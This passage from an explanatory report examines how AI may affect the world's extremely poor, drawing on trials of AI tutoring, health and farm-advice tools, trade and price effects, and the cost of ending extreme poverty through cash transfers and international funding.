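| Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message, Ghana | Randomised; two half-hour sessions a week for eight months | About one extra year of learning, for $5 a student |
| PROMPTS, which answers mothers' health questions, Kenya | Randomised across 40 health facilities | Mothers knew more and sought care more often |
| Early forecasts of the monsoon, Telangana, India | Randomised across 250 villages | Some farmers spent up to a third more on their farms; others saved up to $560 |
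| A business adviser on WhatsApp, Kenya | Randomised among 640 small businesses | No average gain; strong businesses did about 15 percent better, weak ones about 8 percent worse |

The Kenyan business trial is the most worrying for the poorest. Everyone had the same adviser, but the owners who were already doing well were better at choosing which advice to follow. None of the four results is a measure of household consumption. A farmer who spends a third more on seed and fertiliser has less to live on until the harvest, and may lose the money if the forecast is wrong.

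The evidence on AI health tools has a similar gap. In 2025, the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, comparing clinicians who had an AI system checking their decisions with clinicians who did not. Those with the AI made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, but their patients were not clearly more likely to recover. The World Bank finds that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

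Many of the poorest also can't use these tools yet. About 2.2 billion people are offline. In April 2025, 0.7 percent of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with nearly 25 percent in high-income countries. In Sub-Saharan Africa, about a third of rural schools have no regular electricity, and 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. Some tools answer spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so people can use them without internet access or being able to read.

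AI may harm workers who have internet access before it benefits those who don't. A joint study by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, as described in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, found that workers in jobs exposed to automation are often already online, while those whom AI could make more productive often lack a reliable connection.

### Exports, remittances and prices

AI threatens few of the poorest people's jobs. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. People who grow cassava or sell vegetables by the road are more likely to feel the effects through trade and prices.

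AI puts pressure on service exports first. On one large freelance platform, the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025, according to the World Bank. In South Asia, generative AI has cut monthly job listings by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. Other studies find that AI has no measurable effect on outsourcing, or increases it by making the workers more productive. A call-centre worker in Manila is not among the world's poorest, but these industries can matter to people who never work in them. In Kenya, knowledge-intensive services such as finance and software supplied only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. If these services shrink, the government will have less tax revenue for clinics, and market traders will have fewer customers.

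Factory exports may suffer later, though this is only a forecast for now. Poor countries have usually got low-wage factories when wages rose somewhere else. If a factory owner in China can buy robots instead of moving to Ethiopia, the Ethiopian jobs will never exist, and their loss won't appear in any statistics. A robot that costs $4 an hour, like the one that could replace an American electrician, is no threat to the lowest-paid workers already in factories. New York University's Stern Center reported in 2019 that Ethiopian garment workers started on about $26 a month, or roughly 13 cents an hour, so the robot would have to do the work of about 30 of them to match their pay.

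Some developing countries are gaining from the AI boom by making equipment for it. They supply between a third and a half of the world's exports of AI-related goods, depending on the definition. The biggest exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, where few of the extremely poor live.

Demand for minerals reaches poorer places. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more extremely poor people than almost any other country, mines copper, cobalt and tantalum for electronics. Higher prices should raise Congolese incomes, but whoever controls the mines may take the money. In 2024 the M23 rebels captured mines at Rubaya that supply about 15 percent of the world's tantalum, and UN investigators estimated that the rebels made $800,000 a month by taxing the trade.

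Remittances, the money that migrants send home, could rise for a while. Low- and middle-income countries received about $685 billion in remittances in 2024, more than three times total aid. Many migrants work in construction, cleaning or care, and pay for such work rises by a third in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Capable robots would later push that pay down again. There is little evidence yet that AI affects remittances either way, and the very poorest families can rarely afford to send anyone abroad.

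AI is most likely to hurt people who have no connection to it by raising food and energy prices. The World Bank cites an International Energy Agency estimate that electricity use by AI data centres rose 17 percent in 2025. An American data centre can affect people in Malawi, even though it doesn't draw power from their grid, by raising the world price of natural gas, which is also a raw material for fertiliser. If food prices rise by 10 percent, a family that spends 60 percent of its budget on food can buy about 6 percent less overall, unless it also sells food. AI could instead lower food prices by improving forecasts and farm advice, and it is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

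The last channel is profit. Suppose a bank in Nairobi replaces ten clerks, who earn $50,000 a year between them, with an AI service from California. If the service costs $5,000, Kenya as a whole keeps $45,000, though the clerks lose their pay. If the supplier can charge $48,000, almost the whole gain leaves the country. The low price is more likely today, because AI prices are falling and anyone can download free models. The high price would be more likely if a few companies came to control the only models worth using.

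So far, AI appears to have taken little work from the extremely poor and added little to what they consume, so any large gain for them in the next few years would have to come from transfers.

### The cost of ending extreme poverty

In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) used household surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's poor, and calculated that cash payments could cut the poverty rate there from 12 to 1 percent for $170 billion a year. Doing the same worldwide would cost about 0.3 percent of world GDP, or roughly $318 billion a year according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

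The estimate assumes that governments don't know exactly what each household consumes. If they did, they could pay each one the amount it lacked. But suppose two households have the same roof and the same number of goats, and one consumes $1.50 a day per person while the other consumes $3.50. Officials who can't tell them apart have to pay both $1.50 per person a day to lift the first to $3.00. Sahoo and colleagues find that such errors raise the cost to 5.5 times the amount the poor lack, but this is still only 19 percent of what a universal basic income would cost.

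AI might make the programme cheaper by improving its targeting, but the results so far are mixed. The World Bank reports that in Bangladesh, an AI system that used mobile phone data was worse than traditional methods at finding poor households.

The study also used an older poverty line. Acts Social quotes the researchers defining extreme poverty as less than $2.15 a day in 2017 prices. The new line makes the task bigger, and a rough calculation shows by how much:

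1. The extremely poor consume $1.95 a day on average, so they are $1.05 short.
2. For 811 million people, that comes to about $310 billion a year at American prices.
3. If a dollar buys two and a half times as much in poor countries, the shortfall is about $125 billion.
4. Multiplied by 5.5 for imperfect targeting, the cost is roughly $680 billion, or just under 0.6 percent of world GDP.

The next table shows both estimates after ten years of growth, assuming the number of poor people and the amount each lacks stay the same.

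| Yearly cost as a share of world GDP | Today | After ten years of 3% growth | 5% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older line | 0.30% | 0.22% | 0.18% | 0.12% |
| New line, rough estimate | 0.6% | 0.45% | 0.37% | 0.23% |

If the number of poor people grew by a quarter, the cost in future years would rise by a quarter too, but it would still be under 0.6 percent of world GDP with ordinary growth and under 0.3 percent in a boom.

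The poorest countries can't raise this money themselves. *Shortfall of domestic resources to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030* (2024) reviews a calculation by Hoy and Sumner that a 50 percent tax on income above $10 a day in every country could end only about half of the world's extreme poverty. Countries with a GDP per person below about $2,000 a year could not end their own extreme poverty at that tax rate. The paper also cites an estimate by Woodward that growth alone, if its gains were shared as they have been, would take more than a century to end extreme poverty, by which time world GDP per person would exceed $100,000 a year.

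Rich countries could pay now. They gave $212 billion in official aid in 2024, or 0.33 percent of their national income, according to the OECD. That figure includes the cost of hosting refugees at home and many projects that don't target the poorest. If the donors had met the United Nations' 1970 target of 0.7 percent, they would have given about $450 billion. The extra $240 billion or so would cover three-quarters of the $318 billion.

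Donors have instead been cutting aid. Aid grants for poverty reduction fell by 8.7 percent between 2023 and 2024, back to their 2015 level, according to the United Nations' *No poverty*, although the world economy had grown by roughly a quarter since 2015. In 2025 the American government closed its aid agency, USAID, and the OECD forecast that total aid would fall by another 9 to 17 percent that year. Donors' unwillingness to pay has therefore been a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money. In countries at war, it is also often hard to get money to people safely.

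### What cash did in Kenya

Many people worry that large payments would only push up prices. The best test was in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues compared 653 villages randomly assigned to receive the money or not. The payments came to over 15 percent of the local economy's yearly output, which was enough to affect everyone nearby.

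About a year and a half later, recipients were consuming roughly 12 percent more than they would have without the programme. Households that received nothing gained about as much, because recipients spent money at local shops and hired local people. Each dollar of transfers generated about $2.50 of local economic activity. Prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average, probably because many shops and mills had been idle for part of the day and could serve more customers without raising prices.

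In a 2025 follow-up, some of the same economists found that the payments had cut deaths before age one by nearly half. The effect faded once the payments ended.

Cash transfers may raise prices more in places that are harder to supply. In the Philippines, a study found that the national cash programme raised the price of eggs and other fresh foods in remote villages where most households received money. As a result, children in families that got nothing were more likely to be stunted. A programme covering a whole poor country would include many such villages, so it would need to pay nearly everyone there or help traders to bring in more food.

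Another GiveDirectly trial compared three payment schedules in Kenyan villages. Some villages were promised about $22 a month per adult for twelve years, some got the same monthly amount for two years, and some got the two-year total at once. After two years, people in the lump-sum and twelve-year groups had started more businesses and earned more from them than people in the two-year group. People did not work less overall, though many moved from wage jobs into their own businesses. A lump sum is also harder for a later government to take back than a monthly payment. But it raises incomes permanently only if there is something worth investing in, and a new shop needs customers who still have incomes.

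### Sharing across borders

The simplest proposal is a global fund that pays poor people directly. AI companies could give it shares or sign windfall clauses that name it as the recipient, and governments could give it the revenue from a particular tax. France, for example, has taxed air tickets since 2006 to help buy medicines for poor countries. The economist Gabriel Zucman estimated for the G20 in 2024 that a minimum tax of 2 percent on billionaires' wealth would raise $200 to $250 billion a year.

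A permanent fund that paid out 4 percent a year would need about $8 trillion to cover $318 billion. That is slightly less than a fund would need to pay every American $1,000 a year. The obstacle is that the extremely poor, unlike Americans, have no vote in the countries where the money is. Many voters also think their government owes more to its own poor than to foreigners, and Rawls did not extend the difference principle across borders. Critics of aid add that rulers and armed groups can steal it. Payments straight to people's phones reduce that risk, but many of the poorest have no phone, and a government can tax or block the payments.

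A second approach would let countries tax AI companies on what they sell there, wherever the companies are based. This avoids the problem in Benzell and Ye's simulation, where companies leave a country that raises its profits tax when others don't. It could raise useful amounts in India or Brazil, but very little where the extremely poor live. If a country of 20 million people with a GDP of $1,000 per person spent 0.5 percent of its GDP on foreign AI services and taxed them at 10 percent, it would collect $10 million a year, or 50 cents per person. Even this tax may be hard to keep under American pressure. Canada dropped its tax on digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

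AI companies could also give poor countries free access to their models. This is the cheapest way for them to share, since serving another user costs them little, and the trials in Ghana and Kenya suggest that some tools would do a lot of good. But the value of this aid is also the easiest to exaggerate. A company that gave away a million subscriptions priced at $240 a year could claim $240 million in aid, even if few recipients had electricity. The World Bank warns that the market may not supply tools for languages with little digital text, because their speakers cannot pay enough to cover the cost of adapting a model. Funding for adapting models, and for power and phone networks, would probably help more than free subscriptions. Families living on $1.95 a day would also still need food.

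In a boom, aid could grow without any new institution. If donors kept giving 0.33 percent of their national income while their economies grew by 10 percent a year, aid would rise from $212 billion to about $550 billion after ten years. If that percentage kept falling while rich countries' growth sped up, it would be a bad sign for the world's poorest.
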